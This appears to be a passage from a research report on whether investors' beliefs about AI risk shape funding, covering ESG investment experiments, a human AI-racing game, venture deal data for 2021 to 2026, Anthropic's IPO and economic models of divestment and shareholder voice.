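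The task may also not have measured taste alone. Some investors may not have believed that the matches were equally good. Zhang and Zou answer that this would work against their finding, since the ratings showed that investors expected ESG startups to earn less. A desire to look good is harder to rule out. To check for it among founders, they offered a third group a list that favoured female investors, worded almost the same as the ESG list. Demand rose by only 6 points, which could be chance, compared with 14 points for the ESG list. The investors' version of the task had no such group. Investors who rarely meet ESG startups might also pay for introductions because they are hard to get elsewhere, which would be a return motive.

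The ratings could mislead in the opposite direction, because someone who finds ESG irritating may justify the feeling by marking the company down on profit. Unpaid ratings are especially suspect. *Sustainability Preferences* (Bauer, Dong and Jiao, 2025) found that unpaid ratings of how sustainable assets would perform did not predict where people put their money, while expectations measured with financial incentives did. This is another reason to discount the enthusiasm for responsible AI that Fehlinger reported, since nothing depended on the respondents' answers. Bauer and colleagues also found that sustainability labels raised people's expected returns, so investors in general may not share venture investors' pessimism.

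### Do the ratings match real portfolios?

An earlier paper, *Impact Investing and the Venture Capital Industry* (Zhang, 2023), covers about 70 venture investors who rated more than 1,200 invented startups. The 2025 paper's first wave also had 70 investors and the same trial registration, so the two papers almost certainly share these participants and should not count as independent confirmation. The 2023 paper does add some tests. In one, a group of investors could earn more money by forecasting startups' profitability accurately, and their ratings were similar to everyone else's. This makes it less likely that the low profit ratings were only a way of expressing dislike.

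The penalty was concentrated among startups that investors found attractive for other reasons, where an environmental or social mission lowered the profitability rating by 6.6%. Investors also spent eight to ten seconds longer on attractive startups with a mission. Zhang attributes this to the difficulty of evaluating them, because investors also spent longer on other complicated profiles, such as startups with several founders. The slower investors gave less when offered the chance to donate part of a $15 gift card to real startup teams, which suggests that the extra time did not come from enthusiasm.

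Self-described impact investors, who seek social or environmental benefits alongside returns, also expected lower profits from startups with a mission. But they were no less willing to contact these startups, while profit-driven investors were 3.6 points less willing. Impact investors therefore seem to accept a lower expected return for the sake of the mission, which is consistent with their values motivating the choice.

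The ratings also correlated with the actual investments of the investors' firms. Investors at firms with more ESG startups in their portfolios showed more interest in the invented ones, though again only for attractive startups. Zhang and Zou found the same pattern in the larger sample. An investor whose interest in ESG profiles was 10 points higher was about 8 percentage points more likely to work for a firm that had backed an ESG startup. Some of this may reflect the firm's strategy and not the investor's own taste, since investors at a climate fund have to favor climate startups as part of their job.

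Zhang then asked whether investors were right to be pessimistic. Over the year after the experiment, real startups with a mission were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to raise new venture money and about 2 points less likely to close. After two and a half years, they were slightly more likely to have been sold or listed on a stock exchange worldwide, but not in the United States. Investors may have underrated them, but these are only correlations, and a startup that raises another round has not necessarily earned its earlier backers a good return.

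### Why an ESG label is a poor stand-in for a safety label

Evidence about AI companies' ethics comes from surveys, not experiments. *Ethical AI development* (2022), a survey of AI startups, found that 58% had adopted AI principles, and that startups that had already raised later-stage money from institutions were more likely to have done so. Gilbert + Tobin's *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a law firm's summary of related research, describes a link between funding and ethical practices that was significant for startups with three or more such practices. The funding could easily have come first, because a startup with more money can spend more on adopting principles. Some of the practices, such as hiring minority programmers and seeking more representative data, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

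Investors could rate AI safety companies higher or lower than the ESG results suggest. They might expect an environmental mission to add costs but a safety mission to win business customers, as Lightspeed argues, in which case a safety label could raise profit ratings. Or they might expect a cautious AI company to fall behind, and mark it down more heavily than an environmental one. The governance label in the founders' experiment doesn't help settle this, because it mostly described investors who back companies led by women and did not cover who controls a company.

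A bigger difference is that investment in safety depends on beliefs about danger, which the ESG experiments could mostly ignore. Two investors may care equally about other people's lives and expect the same returns, yet only one funds safety because only that one thinks AI is dangerous. Zhang and Zou's equation includes taste and beliefs about profit and access. For AI, it would also need the investor's estimates of the danger and of how much the company changes it. To learn whether beliefs about AI risk move money, an experiment would have to measure the effect of those estimates.

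An experiment that could settle this would use the same design with three changes. First, each AI startup's profile would randomly include either a safety policy, such as delaying releases until outsiders have tested the model, or a commitment to release as fast as possible, or neither. Second, investors would rate how far the company raises or lowers the chance of serious harm to outsiders, as well as its profits. Third, they would give their own probability of an AI catastrophe after rating the profiles, so that the question didn't reveal the study's purpose beforehand. The payment task would offer recommendations that favoured safety-minded startups, fast-moving startups, or startups with some unrelated virtue. The last group would help check whether investors were paying to look good. If beliefs about risk matter, investors who gave high probabilities should pay more for the safety version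 and less for the fast one, even when the expected returns are equal.

Testing the effect of a safety label would take far more investors than the 129 Zhang and Zou found, and they needed two recruitment waves, four years apart, to find those. If the label's effect on the payment task were half what they found for ESG, about 39% of investors would pay instead of 24%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting this difference requires roughly 150 investors in each group, or 450 for an ordinary list, a safety list and one check. Comparing investors who worry about AI risk with those who don't would take even more.

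Real platforms might offer a cheaper way to reach those numbers. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) randomly varied the information investors saw about real startups raising money. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team but not to the startup's progress or its existing lead investors. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors’ Reputation?*, the job site AngelList Talent randomly showed job seekers whether a startup had a top-tier investor, and the same startup drew significantly more interest when they could see that it did. A site could do the same with an accurate safety badge, though clicks wouldn't reveal people's motives.

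None of these designs could be used to study the largest deals. Investors know the few frontier labs by name, so a researcher can't randomly assign Anthropic a different safety reputation. Results for seed-stage companies might not apply to a state investment fund deciding whether to put billions into a lab.

### Racing games

Other experiments study whether a company that has money will cut corners to get ahead. Theorists have modelled this choice for years. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people make it in a game.

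Participants played in pairs over the internet, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

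Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished.

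Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference. A player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. Players did take more unsafe steps in the group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later.

The rules help to explain why a high risk deterred so few people. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe step is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that step carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player trades half of the prize for a 90% chance of all of it.

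After the original predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest was imitation. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was further behind. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates show leaders slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

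AI models are no substitute for more human players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same game, with up to five players in a race. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoff of a choice. Giving them the correct payoff calculations, or changing the code they used to state a choice, could change how they played.

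Even a clear result from human players would be weak evidence about companies with investors. The players risked a few pounds over a few minutes, and 44% of those in the main analysis were from South Africa, recruited through a website for paid research. A company's managers answer to a board and must consider customers, regulators and their reputation. More importantly, a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while the AI accidents that matter most would hurt other people. The gambling task measured how players feel about risking their own money, not whether they believe a technology may kill strangers. The players had no investors, so the game can't show whether a worried shareholder would restrain a company that was losing the race, or whether an eager one would push it to catch up.

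## Where the money went: deal records from 2021 to 2026

Deal records cover the few enormous deals that absorb most of the money going into AI, which experiments can't. They list who invested in which company and usually how much the company raised, but not why anyone invested. They still allow one test of whether beliefs matter, because if investors chose companies according to how dangerous they think AI is, cautious labs and fast-moving labs should have different backers.

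### Why the totals differ

Several firms compile databases of venture deals from regulatory filings, press releases, news reports and contact with investors, and their totals differ. For the first nine months of 2026, CB Insights counted $698.3 billion worldwide, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ. Crunchbase counted $679 billion, according to National Law Review (2026), and the accounting firm KPMG counted $728.3 billion, according to newmoney's *KPMG* (2026).

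The table shows the first-quarter figures as each firm originally published them. They come from CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026), KPMG (2026), and CryptoRank's *Q1 2026 Shatters Venture Funding Records* (2026), which reprints Crunchbase's article.

| Tracker | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | $285.5 billion | $187.2 billion | $698.3 billion |
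| Crunchbase | $297 billion | $159 billion | $679 billion |
| KPMG | $330.9 billion | $170.9 billion | $728.3 billion |

Some of the disagreement comes from differing rules about what to count. CB Insights counts purchases of shares in private companies, plus convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It leaves out other loans, money that investors have promised but not yet paid, and anything a listed company raises. If a company collects a round in instalments, CB Insights counts each instalment when it arrives.

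These rules can change a single entry by billions of dollars. CB Insights recorded $7.5 billion for a January 2026 round by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while Crunchbase and KPMG both recorded $20 billion. CB Insights doesn't explain its figure, but it may have left out loans or earlier instalments, as it had already recorded $7.5 billion for xAI the previous October.

The firms also date some rounds differently. CB Insights counts $10 billion for OpenAI and $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence in the third quarter. KPMG's list of the quarter's largest rounds starts with $5 billion for the data company Databricks and $3.9 billion for the data-centre builder Crusoe, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026). KPMG therefore seems to have left out the OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence money. That money comes to $15 billion, nearly all of the $16.3 billion gap between the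 two firms' totals for the quarter.

Crunchbase and CB Insights keep revising their old numbers. Crunchbase counted $510 billion for the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Adding its $159 billion for the third quarter gives $669 billion. Its current total for the three quarters is about $10 billion higher, so it must have raised its figures for the earlier quarters. CB Insights raised its total for 2023 by 11%, from $289.7 billion in its report on 2025 to $322.3 billion in its next quarterly report. Crunchbase warns that its data on seed rounds arrives with the longest delay, so recent figures probably understate funding for small young companies, which include most safety suppliers.

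None of these databases includes what large companies spend on their own AI. Google pays for Google DeepMind out of its revenue, so the lab's budget never appears as a venture deal, though outside investment in its sister company Isomorphic Labs does. xAI left the private-company records after SpaceX bought it and went public. The figures below therefore cover only the money that private companies raised by selling shares.

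### From the 2021 boom to 2026

Venture investment peaked in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero, and fell by more than half over the next two years. AI then drove the recovery. *Venture Monitor*, a quarterly report by the data firm PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, gives American totals for each year (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

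| Year | All US venture deals | AI companies | AI's share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $358.6 billion | $121.2 billion | 34% | $237.4 billion |
| 2022 | $236.6 billion | $84.1 billion | 36% | $152.5 billion |
| 2023 | $166.2 billion | $70.6 billion | 42% | $95.6 billion |
| 2024 | $215.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 54% | $99.4 billion |
| 2025 | $319.2 billion | $209.0 billion | 65% | $110.2 billion |
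| First half of 2026 | $412.7 billion | $355.9 billion | 86% | $56.8 billion |

The last column has barely changed since 2023. Companies outside AI raised between $95 billion and $110 billion a year, and in 2026 they were on course for slightly more. So the AI boom doesn't seem to have taken money away from other startups, at least in total. Most of the extra money probably came from investors who would otherwise have put it somewhere other than startups, or kept it. The column is an imperfect measure, though, because many ordinary software companies now describe themselves as AI companies and are no longer counted in it.

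The worldwide pattern is similar but less extreme. CB Insights counted $717.3 billion in 2021. Its latest figures are $322.3 billion for 2023 and $470.2 billion for 2025. AI companies took 48% of the 2025 money, or $226 billion. In the first nine months of 2026 they took $495.5 billion, 71% of the total.

In 2026, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic raised $95 billion, together about a third of venture money worldwide and 46% of venture money for AI. The average deal was worth $49.8 million, while the median was $3.4 million. The number of deals fell by 18%.

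AI's share of the money also varies with whether one of these labs is raising. In the first quarter, when OpenAI raised $122 billion, AI companies took about 83% of CB Insights' worldwide total. In the third quarter, when OpenAI raised $10 billion and no Anthropic round made the list of largest deals, the share was 55%. The drop mostly reflects the timing of a few rounds rather than investors losing interest in AI or starting to worry about it.

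Even the agreed figures can mislead. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter, but Stanford and colleagues point out that investors had committed $15 billion of it earlier. CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026) lists the same money as three rounds, of $50 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion, and the two smaller rounds add up to that $15 billion. News reports of a $65 billion round therefore overstated how much investors' enthusiasm had grown in a single month. Stanford and colleagues add that the valuation reported for a large round is usually based on the highest price anyone paid in it, and some investors pay less.

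### Who supplied the money

According to NVCA, American venture funds raised $67 billion from their limited partners in 2025, the lowest sum in nine years, while venture-backed companies received $320 billion. Funds covered part of the difference with money they had raised in earlier years. Much of the rest came from what the industry calls non-traditional investors: corporations, hedge funds, state investment funds and endowments that buy shares directly.

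NVCA reports that non-traditional investors took part in about 30% of the deals in 2025 and that those deals made up 83% of all the money invested. The 83% counts the full size of each round, so if a hedge fund puts $50 million into a $1 billion round, the whole $1 billion is included. NVCA estimates that non-traditional investors themselves contributed at least $80 billion and probably more than $100 billion, which is between a quarter and a third of the total.

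That is still a lot of money from people whom surveys of venture investors mostly leave out. Their reasons for investing may have little to do with the risks of AI, or even with the price of the shares. A cloud company that funds a lab may gain a customer, and a state fund may want its country to have access to the technology. Corporate venture arms put 82% of their money into AI in 2025. Bobby Franklin, who runs NVCA, lists financial returns, jobs, intellectual property and strategic dominance among these investors' possible aims, then writes, "It doesn't matter why they're on the field."

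Nvidia profits whichever AI lab wins, so it has a commercial reason to fund several of them. This matters when judging what its investments show about its beliefs. Venture funds have moved in the same direction. In a contribution to *Venture Monitor*, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan describes one group of funds that now hold large, long-term stakes in a few frontier AI companies, a strategy she compares to private infrastructure finance. These investors care a lot about which labs will have enough computing power and customers to survive. A fund that thinks only a few labs can survive will want shares in as many of them as possible.

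### How much of it was safety money?

The share of funding that went to safety depends almost entirely on how safety is defined. For the same deals, the broadest plausible definition gives a figure more than a hundred times that of the narrowest. The shares in this table are of CB Insights' total of $698.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

| What counts as safety money | Amount | Share of all venture money |
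|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI | $232 billion | 33% |
| Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence | $100 billion | 14% |
| Safety suppliers only | Perhaps $1.5 billion | 0.2% |

The share depends much less on the tracker than on the definition. The same $100 billion is 15% of venture money by Crunchbase's total. Without the Safe Superintelligence round, Anthropic's $95 billion is 13% of KPMG's total.

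One could defend any of the rows, including the first, given the motives of OpenAI's founders. But an investor who thinks every frontier lab makes the world more dangerous would count only the last row, and might subtract the others.

The figure for safety suppliers is a rough guess, because no tracker treats them as a category. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, announced a $150 million round in February 2026, one of the larger ones in the field. Irregular announced $80 million the previous September. The estimate of $1.5 billion equals ten rounds the size of Goodfire's. It may be too high or too low, but suppliers would have had to raise nearly five times as much, about $7 billion, to reach 1% of the total.

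Another reason to think the share is tiny is that most safety suppliers are young, and young companies of every kind get little of the money. Crunchbase counted about $12 billion of seed funding worldwide, across all industries, in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Together, that was less than 5% of all venture money in the half-year.

A broader definition could add companies that protect AI systems from attackers. The investment firm DataTribe found that AI security made up more than a third of American seed deals for cybersecurity companies in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). Most of the companies are working on securing AI agents. In July the data security firm Cyera agreed to buy one such business, Oasis Security, in a $1 billion deal.

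These companies fit Lightspeed's argument that safety sells, but only some of their work bears on catastrophic risk. A tool that stops an outsider from hijacking a company's agent may do nothing about an agent whose goals have gone wrong. Tools that limit what an agent can reach would help with both. Adding the whole category to the last row might make its total several times larger, but it would still be far below the labs' total.

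Safety funding can also be estimated by what the money pays for, regardless of how a company is labeled. In that sample week in July, Anthropic put 6% of its research computing power into safety research. If it put the same share of its $95 billion into safety research, the sum would be $5.7 billion, or 0.8% of world venture money. The real amount is probably smaller, because a lab also has to pay for serving its customers. Even half of that would be more than the guess for all the safety suppliers combined. If a large lab would listen, an investor who wants to fund safety research might therefore achieve more by persuading it to raise its percentage slightly than by funding several suppliers.

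### Do beliefs sort investors?

Several institutions have invested in both leading labs. CB Insights' lists of the largest rounds show Nvidia and the hedge fund D. E. Shaw investing in each. Three more investors backed both labs if we include older investments and those in Anthropic's announcement of its February 2026 round.

| Investor | What it is | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip designer | November 2025 | February 2026 |
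| Microsoft | Software and cloud company | November 2025 | From 2019 |
| Amazon | Retailer and cloud company | From 2023 | February 2026 |
| D. E. Shaw | Hedge fund | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi technology investor | February 2026 | February 2026 |

This is what one would expect of investors who want returns and don't know which lab will win. It also fits the earlier point that fear of extinction gives nobody a financial reason to prefer one company's shares to another's.

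The investors with the most outspoken views are a better test because they have strong beliefs to act on. Andreessen Horowitz took part in OpenAI's $122 billion round and is missing from CB Insights' lists for Anthropic's two big rounds of late 2025 and early 2026, which fits Marc Andreessen's opposition to caution about AI. But Safe Superintelligence, a lab that has promised to build nothing except a safe superintelligence, named the firm among the backers of its first $1 billion in September 2024. The firm would hardly have funded that lab if it objected to backing people who fear AI. Founders Fund, whose co-founder Peter Thiel has often argued that fear of technology is itself dangerous, invested in Anthropic's $30 billion round.

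Beliefs about how fast AI will improve seem to guide some investment. In February 2026, the fund Situational Awareness helped finance MatX, which designs AI chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the fund after writing a series of essays with the same title, arguing that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and that labs were unprepared for the dangers. Expecting rapid progress is a good reason to invest in chip companies, but Aschenbrenner's concerns about safety didn't stop the fund from financing hardware that would speed AI up.

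CB Insights names at most five "select investors" for each round, so a missing name doesn't mean that an investor refused. CB Insights also doesn't give the amount each investor put in, so two investors can appear on both lists even if one placed nearly everything in Anthropic and the other nearly everything in OpenAI. Those differences could reflect beliefs, but the records wouldn't show them.

Commercial pressure can also lead investors to choose between AI labs in ways that look like a belief about AI risk. In October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked the investors in its latest round not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. A fund that backed only OpenAI in those years might have done so to keep its access to the company.

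The biggest gap in the deal records is that they leave out people who chose not to invest. Mike McCormick, for example, owned no shares in any lab when he was interviewed, so the labs' records don't include him. If most investors who worry about AI risk behave as he did, the investors who remain in the data would seem indifferent to it. The overlap among the largest investors is still decent evidence that they don't choose between labs based on how dangerous they think AI is. It is weaker evidence about smaller investors, and no evidence of how many declined to invest in any lab.

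### What a safety label does to the price

Labs that raise money before they have a product allow an unusually clean comparison, because investors have no revenue to look at and are paying for the founders, the plan and whatever the label adds. In 2025 three young labs each raised $2 billion in a single round, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*: Safe Superintelligence; Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati; and Reflection AI, which wants to build powerful models that anybody can download. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* classes the Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines rounds as seed rounds.

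The three companies sold very different stakes for the same amount of money. Press reports at the time gave valuations of $32 billion for Safe Superintelligence and $12 billion for Thinking Machines, and CB Insights gives $8 billion for Reflection AI. At those valuations, Safe Superintelligence sold about 6% of its equity, Thinking Machines about 17% and Reflection AI 25%.

On these numbers the safety-branded lab got the best price by far, but three companies are too few to show that the label was responsible. Safe Superintelligence's co-founder Ilya Sutskever is among the most famous researchers in the field, and investors might have paid as much for his company if it had never mentioned safety. The comparison does count against the claim that investors shun companies that promise to be cautious. Safe Superintelligence told investors not to expect it to sell any ordinary product on the way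 to superintelligence, and they still paid a high price.

Later rounds make the safety label look even less important. Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to CB Insights. But Project Prometheus, a company backed by Jeff Bezos that applies AI to the physical world, had raised $12 billion the quarter before at a valuation of $41 billion, without presenting itself as a safety company. AMI Labs raised a $1 billion seed round in March, though its founder, Yann LeCun, has publicly argued for years that fears of AI wiping out humanity are misplaced. Investors seem willing to pay a great deal to back famous founders, whether or not those founders worry about AI risk.

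Any premium for safety also has to be separated from the premium for being an AI company. In the first quarter of 2026, the median AI startup raising a Series A was valued at $78 million before the new money, 84% more than the median startup outside AI, according to Business Today's *AI startups now make up nearly half of US venture capital market* (2026). At Series D and later, the medians were $4.7 billion for AI startups and about $1.3 billion for the rest. A safety supplier may therefore be valued above a typical software startup because it is an AI company, rather than because it works on safety.

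Anthropic's valuation rose too quickly for its safety brand to be the main cause. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in the second quarter, ahead of OpenAI at $852 billion. Anthropic called itself a safety company at both times. Its fast-growing sales are the obvious candidate for the main cause, though the deal records can't show how much its reputation for safety helped to win them.

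### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In the base offering, it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The share price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

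Those figures imply that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, more than 50% above the valuation at which private investors had bought in during the second quarter. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, but it was close in size to the $95 billion that Anthropic had raised from private investors in the year before it listed.

The offering won't appear in the venture totals, since CB Insights counts a listing as an exit for the earlier investors and leaves out the money it raises. In the classification example, adding the $81 billion to both the safety-branded labs' funding and the total would raise those labs' share from 14% to 23%. For consistency, the total should then also include the $75 billion that SpaceX, by then the owner of xAI, raised when it listed in June, which would lower the share to 21%.

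Anthropic's share price has swung widely since. Thomas Terrats, in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), reports that the shares fell below $83 within a week. According to a later Fortune article, by December 4 they were about 45% above $83, or around $120 each. At that price Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion.

The listing has made it much easier to act on a belief about Anthropic. Until November, a person needed wealth, connections or a place in the right fund to own a stake, and now anybody with a brokerage account can buy or sell one. But almost all of this trading is between investors and gives Anthropic no new money.

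## Models of what one investor's money changes

An investor who buys new shares gives the company money, but if other buyers were waiting, the company would have raised about as much anyway. Economists have modelled the difference one investor makes in several ways, from a one-line calculation to game-theory models in which labs race each other at the risk of disaster.

### The replacement share

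The one-line calculation uses the replacement share, the part of an investment that other investors would have supplied anyway:

extra capital = investment × (1 − replacement share)

Suppose a fund puts $100 million into an AI lab. If other investors would otherwise have supplied half of that money, a replacement share of 50%, the lab has $50 million more than it would have had without the fund. At 95% it has $5 million more, and at 100% it has no more. The arithmetic is the same whether the fund hopes to help a careful lab or worries about helping a reckless one.

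Nobody can observe the replacement share, because it depends on a round that never happened, but one can often guess whether it is high or low. It tends to be low in a company's first round, when few investors know the founders, and in a cold market, when a second offer may take months to find. It is high for a famous company in a boom. In 2024, for example, OpenAI asked its investors not to fund its rivals, which a company short of offers could hardly have done. In a secondary purchase the company receives nothing, so the replacement share is effectively 100% in any market.

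The replacement share is an average over possible outcomes. Suppose a lead investor supplies $30 million of a $100 million round that would have had a 10% chance of collapsing without that investor. On average, the lead's decision is worth $10 million to the company, a third of what the lead put in. If the chance of collapse were 40%, the decision would be worth $40 million and the replacement share would be negative, because the lead brought in other people's money. The share is usually close to 100% for an investor who joins a round that is already full.

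The formula counts only dollars, but finding a replacement also takes time, and a few months can matter a great deal to a lab in a race. The replacement may want different terms or care less about how the company behaves. An investment can also serve as an endorsement. In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one person who declined to join Anthropic's first round explained that investing would have signalled that another AI lab was a good idea.

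### Refusing to hold shares

An investor who thinks AI labs are dangerous might refuse to own shares in them. Once the shares trade on an exchange, someone else holds them instead, but the refusal could still hurt the company by lowering its share price. A company with a lower share price must offer investors a higher return on any new money it raises. That return is its cost of capital, and as it rises, some projects that were barely worth starting stop being worthwhile.

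Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, found that the size of this effect depends almost entirely on three quantities:

- *e*, the share of all capital that belongs to investors who refuse to hold the targeted companies
- *d*, the share of the market that the targeted companies make up
- *ρ*, the correlation between the returns on the targeted companies and on everything else, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated

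The result follows from the standard model of share prices, in which investors spread their money widely and demand extra return only for risk they can't spread away. If a fraction *e* of capital refuses to hold the targeted shares, the remaining investors must hold them all, so each holds 1 ÷ (1 − *e*) times the usual amount, an excess of *e* ÷ (1 − *e*). The excess makes their portfolios riskier, but they can offset most of the extra risk by holding fewer of the other shares, which the refusers buy. The risk that remains is the part that the two kinds of share don't have in common, 1 − *ρ*².

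The compensation they demand for that leftover risk grows with the size of the targeted group, *d*, and with *m*, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds. If the targeted companies are about as volatile as the market, they must offer an extra return of roughly:

*m* × *d* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

Berk and van Binsbergen put *e* at a little under 2% and *d* at about a quarter, and they found that *ρ* was very high. Their answer is 0.44 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. With *e* at 2%, the formula gives the same answer if, for example, *m* is 6% a year and *ρ* is 0.925:

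6% × 0.25 × 0.144 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0044%

For a company raising $1 billion, that comes to about $44,000 a year, which is too little to change a decision about a new factory or data centre.

It takes so many refusers to make a difference because the last term, *e* ÷ (1 − *e*), is 0.02 when 2% of capital refuses and only 1 when half does. With these inputs, about 82% of capital would have to refuse to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, which agrees with Berk and van Binsbergen's conclusion that refusers would need more than 80% of the market. An earlier version of the paper estimated that socially conscious investors raised the cost of capital by 0.35 basis points. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk says that using a trade group's much larger estimate of socially conscious capital raised this figure to only 8 basis points.

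In the data, Berk and van Binsbergen also found little effect on the share prices or cost of capital of companies that entered or left the index followed by the world's largest social index fund. Other theorists are more hopeful. In Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor's model in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium* (2020), investors' preference for green companies makes firms greener and shifts real investment towards the green ones. The mechanism is similar, so the disagreement is mainly about how much money investors with such preferences must have to make a noticeable difference.

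The conclusion is probably the same if investors avoid one AI lab instead of a quarter of the market. A single company is a much smaller target, but it is also more volatile and harder to replace with other shares. A lab might make up 3% of the market, be three times as volatile as the market and have a correlation of 0.6 with everything else. The formula then needs an extra factor of nine, the square of the volatility ratio. If investors with 2% of capital refused to hold the lab, its cost of capital would rise by about 2 basis points.

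The derivation doesn't fit a startup's first round well. It assumes that thousands of investors can cheaply swap one share for another, while a new lab may have only ten plausible backers, each of whom would hold a large stake that is hard to sell. If three refuse, the rest can bargain for a much lower price, or the round may fail. The company also receives the money directly by selling new shares, so a refusal can leave it with less.

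Berk and van Binsbergen's broader argument does apply to startups. They say that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little because many others will fund it, whereas funding an unprofitable one creates a project that otherwise would not exist. If a safety supplier needs $10 million but would be worth only $8 million to ordinary investors, they will turn it down. An investor motivated by values can fund it anyway, at an expected loss of $2 million.

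By the same logic, an investor who expects an excellent return from a safety-branded lab should usually assume that others expect it too, and that the replacement share is high. The main exception is an investor who sees something the market has missed. Someone who took rapid AI progress seriously years before most venture firms did could have made a fortune from an investment that also made a difference.

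### Buying a change, or voting for one

Besides selling shares or subsidising companies, an investor can offer money on condition that a company operates more cleanly. The economists Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp model a founder who can run a business in a dirty way or a cleaner, less profitable way, and who can't raise unlimited money because investors worry about getting it back. Suppose ordinary investors would put $100 million into the dirty version and $60 million into the clean one. A founder who wants to grow picks the dirty version. If a responsible investor offers another $50 million on condition that the founder goes clean, the founder can raise $110 million for the clean version and may well switch.

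In this model, the responsible investor changes the company by relaxing a limit on its funding, so the method works only on companies that face such a limit. An early safety supplier certainly faces one. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep seeking funding, but a lab that can raise its next billion without conditions has no reason to accept conditional funding.

Oehmke and Opp also find that responsible investors must care about harm from companies they don't own. An investor who only wants a clean portfolio will avoid the dirty founder, who then carries on as before. Scarce responsible money is best spent where it prevents the most harm, which may be in an industry that such investors normally avoid. For AI, that could mean offering conditional money to the least careful lab instead of joining other investors in funding the most careful one.

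Daniel Green and Benjamin Roth reach a related conclusion by studying competition between investors. If social investors want to own the most admirable companies, they outbid commercial investors who would have funded those companies anyway, and the commercial money goes elsewhere. Social investors achieve more by backing good companies that commercial investors would narrowly reject. By this reasoning, a safety-minded fund that competes for a place in Anthropic's rounds accomplishes little, even if Anthropic deserves its reputation.

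Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare exit, which means selling a company's shares or boycotting its products, with voice, which means voting and persuading from inside. Suppose a safety measure would cost a $1 trillion company $1 billion and spare outsiders $10 billion of expected harm. A shareholder with $10,000 in the company would lose $10 if the measure passed. The vote matters only if it decides the result, and in that case the shareholder gives up $10 to spare other people $10 billion of expected harm, so even someone who cares very little about strangers should vote yes.

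Exit gives that shareholder no such choice. One person's sale barely moves the price, and the shares go to somebody who cares less. In the model, voice reaches the socially best outcome if most shareholders care slightly about others, while exit generally needs nearly everyone to care a lot. In the Stanford interview, Berk says that about 18% of listed stocks have never been bought by ESG mutual funds. He says investors could gain enough shares to change those companies' policies with far less than the 86% of the market that he earlier estimated selling would need to work.

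But voice works only if shareholders with a majority of the votes are willing to use them. Where founders hold most of the votes, as Anthropic's do on general shareholder matters, even a large number of mildly concerned shareholders can't outvote them.

### What another lab does to a race

An investor in a safety-branded lab has to consider both whether the money reaches the lab and whether the lab's existence makes the world safer, since a new competitor may push all the other labs to move faster.

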